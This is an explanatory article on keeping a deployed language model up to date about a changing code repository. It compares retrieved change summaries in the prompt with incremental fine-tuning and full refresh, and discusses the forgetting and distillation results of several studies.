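# Keeping a Deployed Language Model Up to Date: Retrieved Change Summaries versus Fine-Tuning

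## Why does a deployed model go out of date, and what can be done about it?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which token is likely to come next, appending it and repeating. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* for developers puts a token at about 3.5 English characters. The model's predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Facts enter the weights as a by-product, because a model that can name the capital of France, for example, is better at predicting text about France.

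A developer trains a model on text up to a certain date, called the training cutoff, and then releases it. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that a model may lack accurate information about anything after its cutoff. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for the company's top model as of September 2026. Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, that model reached Google's cloud customers on 9 November, more than four months after its cutoff.

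A deployed model's weights do not change when the world does, and nothing in them marks a fact as expired. If a fact has changed since the training cutoff, the model can state the old version as fluently as it did when that version was true. A stale answer is one that was correct before a change but is wrong after it. Answers about software go stale quickly because developers change code every day. They are also convenient to study because a program that follows a stale answer often fails when run.

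### Stored knowledge and the prompt

A model can draw on its stored knowledge, which is what it can answer from its weights alone, and on the prompt, which is everything it receives for one request: the instructions, the question and any documents that the application adds. Stored knowledge is available for every request, but the application has to send the text in the prompt again each time. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, about a million tokens for GPT-6 Astra.

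Most teams have too many documents to include in every prompt, so they use retrieval. When a question comes in, a component called the retriever searches a collection of documents, and the application adds the best matches to the prompt. The model can then answer questions about events after its training cutoff, or about information that was never public, without changes to its weights. A model whose weights don't change after deployment is called a frozen model. Retrieval can only help with what the retriever finds. Even when the prompt contains the new version of a fact, the old version is still in the model's weights.

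Fine-tuning changes the stored knowledge itself. The team prepares examples, typically questions with the desired answers, and the training software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer. It then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability, and repeats this over the whole set, often several times. The software can't simply overwrite a fact, because no fact is stored in a single place in the weights. The same weights affect many answers, so an adjustment that fixes one answer can disturb others.

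Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A very common alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, and the model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, they hold only 131,072 numbers between them, less than one percent as many. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less training data, and full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality. The add-on, usually called an adapter, is a separate file, so a team can remove it or train a replacement.

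### One change, looked at three ways

Suppose a team keeps a program in a repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history. On Monday the team fine-tunes a model on a snapshot of the repository, meaning its state at that moment, so that developers can ask the model questions about the code. On Tuesday a developer changes the function that emails a report to a user:

```
Monday    mail.py           def send_report(user):
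Tuesday   notify/mail.py    def send_report(user, format):
```

The function now needs a second piece of information, the format of the report, and its file has moved into a folder called `notify`. The developer also replaces single quotation marks with double ones throughout the file and corrects the spelling in a comment. The diff, a line-by-line record of the changes between the two snapshots, contains all of these edits.

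In *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh*, Sharma, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to name the files a developer should open for a given question. They distinguish three kinds of change that call for different treatment. Structural changes are renames, moves and deletions, such as the move from `mail.py` to `notify/mail.py`. After that move, the model's old answer to "Where is the code that sends reports?" still identifies the right code but gives a path that no longer exists. Structural changes are the easiest to repair from outside the model. Git, the standard tool for recording the history of code, can list renamed and deleted files. Sharma and colleagues use that list to build an alias map, a table that links each old path to its new one or marks the file as deleted. A program can then correct `mail.py` to `notify/mail.py` after the model has answered. This repair can fail because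 Git infers a rename from how similar the two files are, so a file that somebody moved and heavily rewrote on the same day can look like one deletion and one unrelated addition.

The new quotation marks and the corrected comment are cosmetic. They change no answer that a developer would care about, so the model doesn't need to be updated for them. But if nobody filters them out, they take up tokens in any prompt that contains the raw diff, and a training set built from that diff may include questions about punctuation.

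The extra argument is a behavioural change, meaning that the code does something different or requires different input. An alias map doesn't help with this kind of change. A developer who follows Monday's answer and writes `send_report(user)` gets an error as soon as the line runs, which at least reveals the problem. If `format` had a default value that sent a PDF attachment instead of the earlier plain text, the old call would still run and users would start to receive PDFs without any error. Behavioural changes are also the most likely to be missed in a file whose name and general appearance stay the same.

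Real commits mix the three, as this one does. The distinction matters when reading test results, because a model that gives the old path for the right file has made a much smaller mistake than one that gives the right path and the wrong call. A scorer that only compares strings marks the first mistake wrong and may not detect the second.

### What a good update must do

Judging an update takes more than asking about the thing that changed. *Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Code Comprehension* (Wolf, Rani and Gall, 2026) sets out four requirements, three of which concern something other than the new answer, and tests a training method against them. Its example is a change to the signature of a function called `Executor.map()`, meaning the list of inputs the function takes. The example below applies the same requirements to `send_report`, with two invented details: the function raises an error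 if the user has no email address, and a similar function, `send_alert(user)`, sits in another file that has not changed.

| Requirement | Test question | What the model should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Give the new answer | How do I call `send_report`? | `send_report(user, format)` |
| Stop giving the old one | Write a script that emails every user a report. | No call with `user` alone |
| Keep what is still true | What if the user has no email address? | An error, as before |
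| Leave closely related facts alone | How do I call `send_alert`? | `send_alert(user)`, as before |

Giving the new answer and dropping the old one are nearly the same thing for a single question with a single short answer, but in ordinary use a model can do one without the other. It may give the new signature when somebody asks for it directly and still write the old call in the middle of a long script, where the signature is not the subject. It may also mix the old and new signatures, explaining that `send_report(user)` works and that `format` is optional. A model that declines to answer has dropped the old answer without giving the new one.

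The third requirement is retention, which is how well the model still answers questions whose answers have not changed. Most of a repository stays the same from one day to the next, so a small drop in retention can lose developers more correct answers than the update gains them. The fourth requirement is to avoid spillover, where the model wrongly applies a change to similar functions. For example, `send_alert` resembles `send_report` in name and purpose, so a model trained on many examples in which a sending function takes a `format` may begin to add one to `send_alert`. The two requirements overlap in practice, because Wolf and colleagues take many of their retained facts from the same file that changed. Spillover is still worth testing separately, since errors on the few functions closest to the change would barely affect an average over the whole repository.

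These requirements conflict. A model that is never updated keeps its old knowledge, both true and stale, so it passes the last two tests as well as it ever did but fails the first two. Training it harder on the change improves its results on the first two but risks worse results on the last two. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a tension between freshness and retention. A method's score on new questions is therefore hard to interpret without its score on old ones.

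### Three options, and who has them

Prompt updating places retrieved descriptions of recent changes in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Incremental fine-tuning trains the existing model further on examples made from recent changes. Full refresh retrains the repository-specific part of the model from scratch on the latest snapshot.

Prompt updating can use raw diffs, documentation or change summaries. A change summary explains in a few sentences of plain English what an update changed. The summary of the `send_report` change would state that the function moved to `notify/mail.py` and now requires a `format`. The method's full name is prompt injection of updates, but "prompt injection" is also the name of an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, so the shorter name avoids confusion. A coding agent, meaning a model that can open files and run commands by itself,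 gets new information in a similar way. When it opens `notify/mail.py`, the new signature goes into its prompt and its weights don't change.

For a full refresh, Sharma and colleagues train a new set of LoRA adapters on the current code to replace the set trained on the older code, without repeating pretraining. They also report that teams combine the options, doing a full refresh after a major release or a large reorganisation and using one of the lighter methods between refreshes.

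A team's options depend first on whether it has access to the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a team that does so can use all three options if it has enough hardware. Teams without the hardware can pay a cloud service to do the training. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026) announced such a service in February for OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Qwen models on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for hosting models. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces several responses to each prompt and learns from feedback on them, so the team needs fewer prepared answers.

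The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests over the internet. Customers can always change the prompt, but they can fine-tune the model only if the provider offers it. By late 2026, fine-tuning was mostly no longer available for the strongest closed models.

OpenAI is shutting down its fine-tuning service. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning. For older models, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base model, which it will do for GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

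Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own interface, although it invites interested customers to ask. The one alternative was Amazon Bedrock, where AWS opened fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, to all customers in November 2024. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service that could tune a Claude model. In June 2026 Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, it had moved on 10 March to "Legacy" status, which rules out new fine-tuning jobs, in the only region where customers could tune it. AWS removed it from that region on 10 September.

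Google is the exception among the three. On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud made fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash, along with continuous tuning, which lets a customer train an already tuned model further. Continuous tuning makes incremental fine-tuning possible, and a new job on the original model would serve as a full refresh, so a Gemini 3.8 Flash customer has all three options without holding the weights. The announcements of the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon models in the same month list many features but do not mention tuning. Tuning is also available only on Google's cloud platform. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* explains that the simpler interface for individual developers has had no tunable model since May 2025.

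A provider can stop offering fine-tuning for a model even when the model is open. In June, Bedrock listed seven of Meta's open-weight Llama models as available for fine-tuning. AWS retired four of them in July and moved the other three to Legacy status on 30 September, so Bedrock no longer accepts new fine-tuning jobs for any of the seven. A team with its own copy of Llama can keep fine-tuning it elsewhere. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained with, so a team that switches to a newer model has to train again. It can reuse its change summaries unchanged, because they are text that goes into the new model's prompt.

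Providers present fine-tuning mainly as a way to adapt a model to a task or style, rather than to keep its facts current. Google Cloud recommends fine-tuning on example answers for strict output formats, classification, extracting names and similar items from text, and style or tone. Anthropic lists a specific domain, task or writing style as the uses for fine-tuning, and recommends retrieval for tasks that need up-to-date information. This advice is weaker evidence than a measured comparison on changing code, because it is written for customers with many kinds of task and Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning for general sale.

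## How are change summaries put into the prompt, and what do they leave out?

Prompt updating needs a program that turns repository changes into text and selects the relevant parts for each question. Sharma and colleagues published the commands and prompts for such a pipeline. Their model answers a developer's question with a list of files to open, which affects what their summaries contain.

### From the repository to the prompt

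The pipeline first has Git compare two snapshots, the one the model learned and the current one. Git gives each file that differs a status letter: M for modified, A for added, D for deleted or R for renamed. A renamed file also gets a score for how similar its old and new versions are. The entry for the file that contains `send_report` might look like this:

```
R085    mail.py    notify/mail.py
```

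The two versions are 85% similar in this invented case. By default, Git reports a rename only when the similarity is at least 50%.

The published command covers only files with certain extensions, such as `.py`, `.java` and `.sql`. The list omits common configuration formats such as YAML and TOML, so the later steps of the pipeline never receive changes to settings in those files.

A program then builds the alias map from the renamed and deleted files. The map is used to correct old paths in the model's answers. It also helps retrieval, since a question that mentions `mail.py` can still lead to a summary filed under the new path. But each old path has only one entry, so the map can't represent a file that a developer has split in two. Sharma and colleagues list split and merged files among the map's weak points.

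Their sample output from Flask, a Python tool for building websites, has a related problem. The alias map lists `flask/__init__.py` as deleted, but according to the summary of the same change, its contents moved into `src/flask/__init__.py`. A program that relied on the map would discard the model's old answer instead of just correcting the folder. Sharma and colleagues suggest attaching a confidence level to each entry and showing unresolved cases to a person.

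Next, a language model summarises the changes, one file at a time. It receives the file's path and its diff, with five unchanged lines around each edit for context. Its instructions are to write three to five short sentences that name the affected functions and classes, without speculation, and to make clear when an edit only affects formatting or comments. The program shortens very long diffs to limit the size of the request. For a private repository, the summarising model has to run somewhere the team trusts, because it receives the code.

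A good summary of Tuesday's change would be:

> `mail.py` moved to `notify/mail.py`. The function `send_report` now requires a second argument, `format`, after `user`. Calls that pass only `user` raise an error. The other edits, to quotation marks and a comment, do not affect behaviour.

The pipeline writes each summary once and can reuse it for every later question. A summary can also take far fewer tokens than the diff it replaces. *ComBeautify* (Raj, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) used Code Llama 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, to summarise changes from open-source projects. The average diff had 20,324 characters and the average summary had 688, or about 5,800 and 200 tokens at 3.5 characters per token. The model was told to be brief without omitting any important context. This is difficult because it has to choose what to keep before anyone has asked a question.

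A raw diff avoids this choice because it contains every edit. However, *What a diff makes* (2025) concluded that models can, but do not necessarily, do well on coding tasks with diffs. It asked several models how many functions contained an error, giving them either plain code or a diff. Sharma and colleagues found that English summaries overtook raw diffs as the gap between the two snapshots grew.

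When a developer asks a question, the retriever selects a few relevant summaries. Sharma and colleagues call their retriever lightweight and do not specify its search method. It can rank summaries of formatting-only changes lower, which leaves more room in the prompt for the others. Because the retriever searches the summaries, it can't match a question to a detail that the summariser left out.

The last step puts the selected summaries into the prompt, together with instructions and the question. Adapted to a question about how to call a function, a shortened version would look like this:

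```
You know this repository as it stood on Monday. The updates below
describe later changes. If an update conflicts with what you remember,
follow the update. Otherwise, rely on what you remember.
```

UPDATES
notify/mail.py: Moved from mail.py. The function send_report now
requires a second argument, format, after user. Calls that pass only
user raise an error.

QUESTION
How do I email a user their report?
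```

The desired answer is `send_report(user, format)`, imported from the new location. In the original, the model must return only a list of file paths, leave out deleted files, and return an empty list if it isn't confident. It may also name files that no update mentions, because most of the repository has not changed.

This prompt is meant for a model that has already learned the old repository. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the older snapshot before freezing it. A general-purpose model has no stored knowledge of a private repository, so it needs the current code or documentation in the prompt as well as the list of changes. It has usually learned an older version of a popular public library, so a description of what has changed since then can be useful by itself.

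### Is a short description enough?

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Lag Behind* using public Python libraries, which are collections of functions that other programs can call. They collected 270 updates from eight libraries, including NumPy, pandas and the scientific computing library SciPy, which supplied 118 of them. The 11 models all had training cutoffs before December 2023, and the updates came from library versions released after that. Ten models were open-weight, from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen families, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

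Each model had to write a short program showing how to use the updated function. In one condition, the prompt contained only a brief description of the update, for example that SciPy has removed its `histogram` function and that NumPy's should replace it. In the other condition, the prompt also contained the function's documentation, with its signature, an explanation of each parameter and any available examples.

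Ashik and colleagues measured success in two stages. GPT-5 mini first judged whether the program adopted the update at least in part, and it agreed with human judges on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran the programs that passed, using the library version that introduced the change. With a description alone, 74.64% of outputs adopted the update and 42.55% of those ran. With documentation, 92.87% adopted it and 66.36% of those ran.

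The second percentage in each pair covers only the outputs that passed the first stage, so the two have to be multiplied to give the share of usable code:

- Description only: 0.7464 × 0.4255 ≈ 32%
- Description and documentation: 0.9287 × 0.6636 ≈ 62%

Documentation therefore almost doubled the share of usable code. These results are approximate, because the published averages give each kind of update equal weight even though there were far more modified functions than replaced ones. Counting the individual outputs gives about 34% without documentation and 58% with it. Some of the usable code may also be wrong, since a program can run without an error and still produce the wrong result.

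The table breaks down the same counts by kind of update. Each percentage is the share of all outputs that both adopted the update and ran.

| Kind of update | Updates | Description only | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old function replaced by another | 45 | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Existing function modified | 128 | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function added | 97 | 33% | 61% | 73% |
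| All | 270 | 34% | 58% | 67% |

Given only a description, the models did about equally badly on all three kinds of function. Adding documentation helped much less with modified functions than with the other two kinds. For two models, it reduced the number of working programs for modified functions, from 94 to 87 for GPT-4o mini and from 44 to 17 for CodeLlama-13B.

Ashik and colleagues suggest that modified functions are hard because so little about them changes. The function keeps its name, and often only one parameter is different, so the new call conflicts with a very similar one the model has already learned. When a function is replaced, the model often knows the replacement from training and only has to switch to it. A new function has no earlier version for the model to confuse it with, although models sometimes invented a function with a plausible name instead. `send_report` is a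 modified function, the hardest kind, because it kept its name and gained an argument.

The models' errors fit this explanation. Even with the most helpful prompt, 195 of the 2,970 outputs failed to adopt the update. Of the failures involving modified functions, 43.4% used the right function but ignored the change to its parameters. Another 781 outputs adopted the update but did not run, 26.6% of them because of wrong parameters.

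The most helpful prompt added two instructions to the documentation. The first was to reason about the update before writing any code. The second was to check that the finished program no longer used the old function, included all required parameters, had no invented arguments and was valid Python, and to write it again if any check failed. Among programs that adopted the update, the two instructions together raised the share that ran from about 66% to 74%. Ashik and colleagues report this as a gain of 11.33%, relative to the starting figure. Most of the gain came from the self-check.

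The model always had the documentation during the self-check, so these results don't show that self-checking would make up for what a short description leaves out. If the prompt never mentions the parameter's name, the model has nothing to check its guess against.

Today's strongest models would probably score higher on all of these tests. GPT-4o mini, the best model in the study, produced usable code in 57% of cases with a description, 72% with documentation, and 80% with documentation and the self-check. Of the programs that adopted the update but did not run, 47.9% failed for reasons unrelated to it, such as syntax errors, and stronger models make fewer of those. But even a stronger model has to guess any detail missing from the prompt.

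A change summary of three to five sentences falls somewhere between the two conditions. It can say more than a brief description and can include the function's new signature, the part of the documentation a caller needs first. Its value depends on whether the summariser included the right details and described them accurately.

### How accurate are model-written summaries?

None of the studies below checked summaries exactly like those of Sharma and colleagues. The closest evidence comes from commit messages, the short descriptions that developers attach to a set of changes. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, had three small models write a message for each of 268 diffs and checked the results by hand. Between 14.2% and 21.6% of the messages contained an error, such as contradicting the diff. Another 7% to 16% were too generic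 to be informative.

One model described a change to Nomad, a program for running software on many machines, as a fix for protocol version 3, but the code added support for versions below 3. In a related test, a model wrote review comments on code changes. In one change, a developer had added a third argument, `false`, to a function call, the same kind of edit as the one to `send_report`. The model recommended passing the second argument, which was already there, and did not mention the new one.

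The largest of these models had 8 billion weights, and all three had been fine-tuned for the task, so the rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of progress. The researchers made three small edits to each of 50 short Python programs written by people, and every edit changed what the program did. A model explained each program before and after an edit, and the researchers judged whether they could identify the edit by comparing the two explanations. They could identify 49.3% of the edits from GPT-4's explanations and 85.3% from GPT-5.2's.

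Some of the failed explanations were too general to include the changed detail, so they fitted both versions of the program. The others described the old behaviour. For example, GPT-4 explained that a function returned the smallest item in a collection, both before and after an edit that made it return the last one. A summariser that makes this mistake puts outdated information into the summary meant to update the model.

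A diff makes the summariser's task easier by marking the edited lines, but real changes can be much harder in other respects. The 50 programs were mostly single functions. On a separate set of programs, GPT-4 scored 76.5% on single functions but only 17.3% on programs that run several tasks at once. Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on those.

When a coding agent finishes a task, it often opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes with a description for human reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 agent-written pull requests from everyday use and found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

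The true rate is probably higher, because the automatic detector caught only about 55% of the mismatches that people had found in a test sample. It checks whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, whether the files include the types that the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the kind of task. A wrong parameter name would pass all three checks. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their diffs, but it relied on similarity scores, which may also miss small errors. For example, a description of `send_report(user)` is very similar to one of `send_report(user, format)`.

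Studies differ on whether invented or omitted changes are more common. Gong and colleagues classified 432 flawed descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant ones. An agent may describe changes it planned but did not make, an error that is probably less likely when a summariser receives only the diff. For text based on a diff, *CoRaCMG* (2025) suggests that omission is the larger problem. Three raters scored commit messages for 370 changes, and the best system, which used DeepSeek-R1, received 3.81 for correctness but 3.22 for completeness.

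Giving the summariser more material does not always help. In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026), two raters scored messages for 50 changes, and adding the project's commit history to the prompt lowered the scores. The study suggests that the extra text leads models to include unrelated details or overlook important changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe single commits precisely but are worse than people at combining several into one summary. Both results support Sharma and colleagues' choice to summarise one file at a time, though this has a drawback when a change affects several files.

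### Which missing details cause errors?

How much an omission matters depends on what the model is asked to do. Sharma and colleagues ask their summariser to name functions and classes, but not parameters or default values. This hardly matters for their own task, because a model can send a developer to `notify/mail.py` without knowing what arguments `send_report` takes, but a model that has to write the call needs to know them.

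A summary such as "Report emails now support several formats" is accurate but leaves out that the new argument is required, so the model may still write `send_report(user)`. A summary that mentions a required output format without naming the parameter could lead to `send_report(user, output_format="pdf")`. Both calls fail as soon as they run.

Omitting a new default value from the summary can do more damage, because the old call keeps running, as in the earlier case of the unexpected PDFs. The new default may be a single word in the diff, so a short summary can easily leave it out. In the study by Khatib and colleagues, changed values were the easiest kind of edit for GPT-5.2, but its explanations still failed to reflect 4 of the 50.

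A program can supply these details without a model by reading the new signature from the file, including any default values, and copying it word for word below the summary. For `send_report` this would take only a few tokens. The documentation is still useful for what a signature leaves out, such as the values a parameter accepts. Ashik and colleagues recommend that coding tools fetch current documentation automatically whenever a task involves a library.

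Effects on other files are harder to recover. Suppose `jobs/nightly.py` calls `send_report(user)` every night. If the developer corrected that call on Tuesday, the file has its own diff and summary. If the developer forgot, the code no longer works, but the pipeline produces no summary for the file because it hasn't changed. The summary of `notify/mail.py` can't cover the problem either, because the summariser received only that file's diff. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a research review, concludes that good summaries of code changes depend heavily on handling such dependencies between files. A search for every call to a changed function would find `jobs/nightly.py`, and the pipeline could add the results to the summary.

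Some details never reach the summariser. *LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool that reports changes in a software release and passes at most 50 commits to the model. Sharma and colleagues cut each file's diff at a set number of characters. Git lists edits in file order, so this removes the edits nearest the end of the file. If `send_report` is the last function in a long file, the summariser may receive the new quotation marks but not the new argument. It would then correctly describe what it received as a formatting change, and the retriever could rank the summary lower. Summarising a long diff in parts would avoid this but require more requests to the model.

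## How is a model fine-tuned on recent changes, and what does the training damage?

Change summaries can also be used for training. In incremental fine-tuning, a program turns recent changes into question-answer pairs, and the model trains on them until it can answer without any update in the prompt. Requests then need no retriever or extra tokens, but the same training can damage knowledge that was still correct.

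### From changes to training examples

Sharma and colleagues make new training examples in two ways. In the first, a language model receives the path of a changed file and a summary of its diff, and writes questions that a developer might ask about the change. Each question must name a function, class, parameter or constant that changed, and each answer is the shortest list of files the developer would need. For Tuesday's change, the question might be "Where do I set the `format` of a report email?", with `notify/mail.py` as the answer. In the second, the language model receives the whole current file instead of the diff summary, and writes questions that require understanding the file.

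Summaries keep the training focused on the edited lines, but their errors and omissions carry over into the examples. Whole files suit a change whose effects spread through a class, although some of the resulting questions will be about code that didn't change. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, summaries worked better for a period with many renames and deletions, and whole files worked better for one with many behavioural changes.

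The published rule takes new examples only from files that Git marks as modified or added. Git marks a moved file as renamed even if its contents changed too, so the rule would skip Tuesday's change to `send_report`. A team that copies the pipeline should extend the rule to renamed files with real edits.

The training set can also include old examples from the earlier snapshot, a technique called replay. A blocklist first removes every old example that involves a changed file, so that the model doesn't train on conflicting answers. This also removes examples that are still correct. `send_report` raises an error for a user without an email address on both Monday and Tuesday, but an old example about that error would be removed because the file changed. Wolf and colleagues instead have a model write retention questions about the unchanged behaviour of the changed file. This protects the knowledge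 closest to the edit, provided that model correctly identifies what stayed the same.

### Learning rate, passes and replay

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the number of epochs is the number of passes through the training set. Raising either one usually makes the model learn the new answers more firmly, but it also moves the weights further from the values that produced the old answers. Replaying old examples counteracts this, because when an adjustment for a new answer makes the model worse at an old example, the error on that example pushes the weights back.

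Sharma and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.00004, between 0.3 and 2.5 passes over the training data, and up to four old examples for each new one. Adding old examples lengthens each pass, so they generally trained for fewer passes as the share of old examples grew. The best ratio of old to new examples varied by repository.

One of their series, on the pandas library, shows the effect of the first two settings without any replay. Before the update, the model answered 42.0% of the old questions and 30.2% of the new ones correctly. The researchers then trained it on 350 new examples:

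| Training | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 30.2% |
| Low learning rate, few passes | 39.5% | 24.0% |
| Low learning rate, more passes | 34.5% | 29.2% |
| Higher learning rate, more passes | 31.0% | 24.0% |

Heavier training caused more forgetting. More passes over the training data helped with the new questions, but a higher learning rate cancelled the gain, and no setting beat the model without the update. Other series had better results, so this one is mainly a warning that fine-tuning can cause forgetting without any benefit.

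### Why learning new facts damages old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of new facts from the effect of fine-tuning itself in a controlled experiment on general knowledge, described in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first asked a model each question many times, with different examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set. Most of the results are for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, but models with 7 and 8 billion weights followed the same pattern.

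In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then began to learn the unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. A model trained only on known facts finished at 96%, so the damage here came from learning new facts.

Half of this training set was facts the model already knew, which is much like replay at a ratio of one to one. At the end of training, the model still got 99% of those right, but it had forgotten many known facts that were not in the set. Replay can therefore preserve the examples it includes while doing little for other facts. This matters for a repository because nobody can write an example for every fact in it.

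Kaplan and colleagues call these new errors hallucinations, a common term for false statements that a model presents as fact. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other controlled studies in which fine-tuning on unknown facts increased hallucinations in both short answers and longer texts.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some names were built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers such as `Loc_fcfb46ee`. After the model learned that Bergadena was in Greece, it could start to place Milan there too. With 10,000 invented places, the model's score on real places dropped 10.3 points when the names were realistic, 7.2 and 3.8 points when they were partly random, and 2.1 points when they were random identifiers. With a million places, the score dropped 39 points with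 realistic names and no more than 4 with identifiers.

These results count against the idea that the model simply runs out of room, since a million random identifiers did little harm. Kaplan and colleagues explain them with a simplified model of memory. The network represents each subject, such as Milan, as a list of numbers called a key. Training on a new fact about subject *j* also shifts the score of every possible answer for an old subject *h*:

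```
shift = η × (pull on that answer) × (overlap between the keys of j and h)
```

Here η is the learning rate. The pull depends on the new answer, so training on Bergadena raises the score of Greece. Because the keys of Bergadena and Milan overlap heavily, it also raises the score of Greece for Milan. The model loses the old fact once a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

The shifts from many new facts add up. If *M* is the number of new facts, the accumulated overlap for an old subject is *S* = *M* × the average squared overlap. The chance of forgetting then depends on this ratio:

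```
m / (η × √(S / d))
```

The smaller the ratio, the more likely the model is to forget a fact. The margin *m* is how far the correct answer was ahead before training, and *d* is the number of dimensions in a key. Weakly held facts are easier to lose, and lowering the learning rate protects all facts. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk rather than exact rates of forgetting.

Code may be a hard case for the same reason, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test it. Developers build many names from a small set of words, as with `send_report` and `send_alert`, so the keys of neighbouring functions probably overlap. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that after a model learns new facts, the words in the new answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. In code, the model could then add `format` to calls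 that don't accept it.

Some changes to the training reduce the damage. The same 2025 paper proposes KnownPatch, which adds a small number of known facts near the end of training and makes the model less likely to invent answers. Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, in which they train the model on known facts for one pass and save a frozen copy. They then continue training with the unknown facts included, and add a second term to the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) to penalise the model for drifting away from the copy's output probabilities. Accuracy on the held-out facts then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning. On 15,000 general instruction examples, the drop was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 7.4 without it.

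Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA in several sizes, along with methods that penalise large changes to the weights. Accuracy on the held-out facts ended between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Training a small adapter takes fewer resources, but it can still change the answers to old questions. Training only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, kept accuracy at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts, too few for a useful update.

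### Distilling an update into the weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. To put an update into the weights, the teacher can be the same model with the update in its prompt. The student receives the same text without the update and has to learn to respond as if it were there. For `send_report`, the process would go as follows:

1. A language model writes varied questions and answers about the change.
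2. The teacher processes each one with the change summary in its prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The student processes the same text without the summary.
4. The training software adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Updatable Large Language Models by Integrating Context into Model Parameters*, write the goal as minimising this quantity, averaged over many sentences *s*:

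```
KL( P_old(s | x)  ‖  P_new(s) )
```

*P_old*(*s* | *x*) is the probability that the original model, the teacher, gives the sentence *s* when it has the update *x*. *P_new*(*s*) is the probability that the updated model, the student, gives the sentence without the update. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. After `send_report(user,` the teacher would give `format` a high probability and the student would not, so training adjusts the weights a lot. Where the update makes no difference to the next token, the teacher and student already agree, so the weights barely change.

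The variety of the questions also matters. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on the sentence "David likes apples", which may fail when asked what fruit David likes. Training on several questions about the same fact gives the model practice in using it. They also mix in unrelated text to preserve the model's general abilities. The method takes roughly twice as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, because it also involves generating the questions and running the teacher.

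*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on questions that require a simple inference. For example, the model learned that *Dracula* is a horror series and then had to choose how watching it would make someone feel. The model, GPT-Neo, has 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by today's standards. The last column shows the model's accuracy on questions about other subjects.

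| Update method | Questions about the new fact | Questions about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and generated sentences | 66.5% | 28.8% |
| Distillation on generated sentences | 65.9% | 32.5% |
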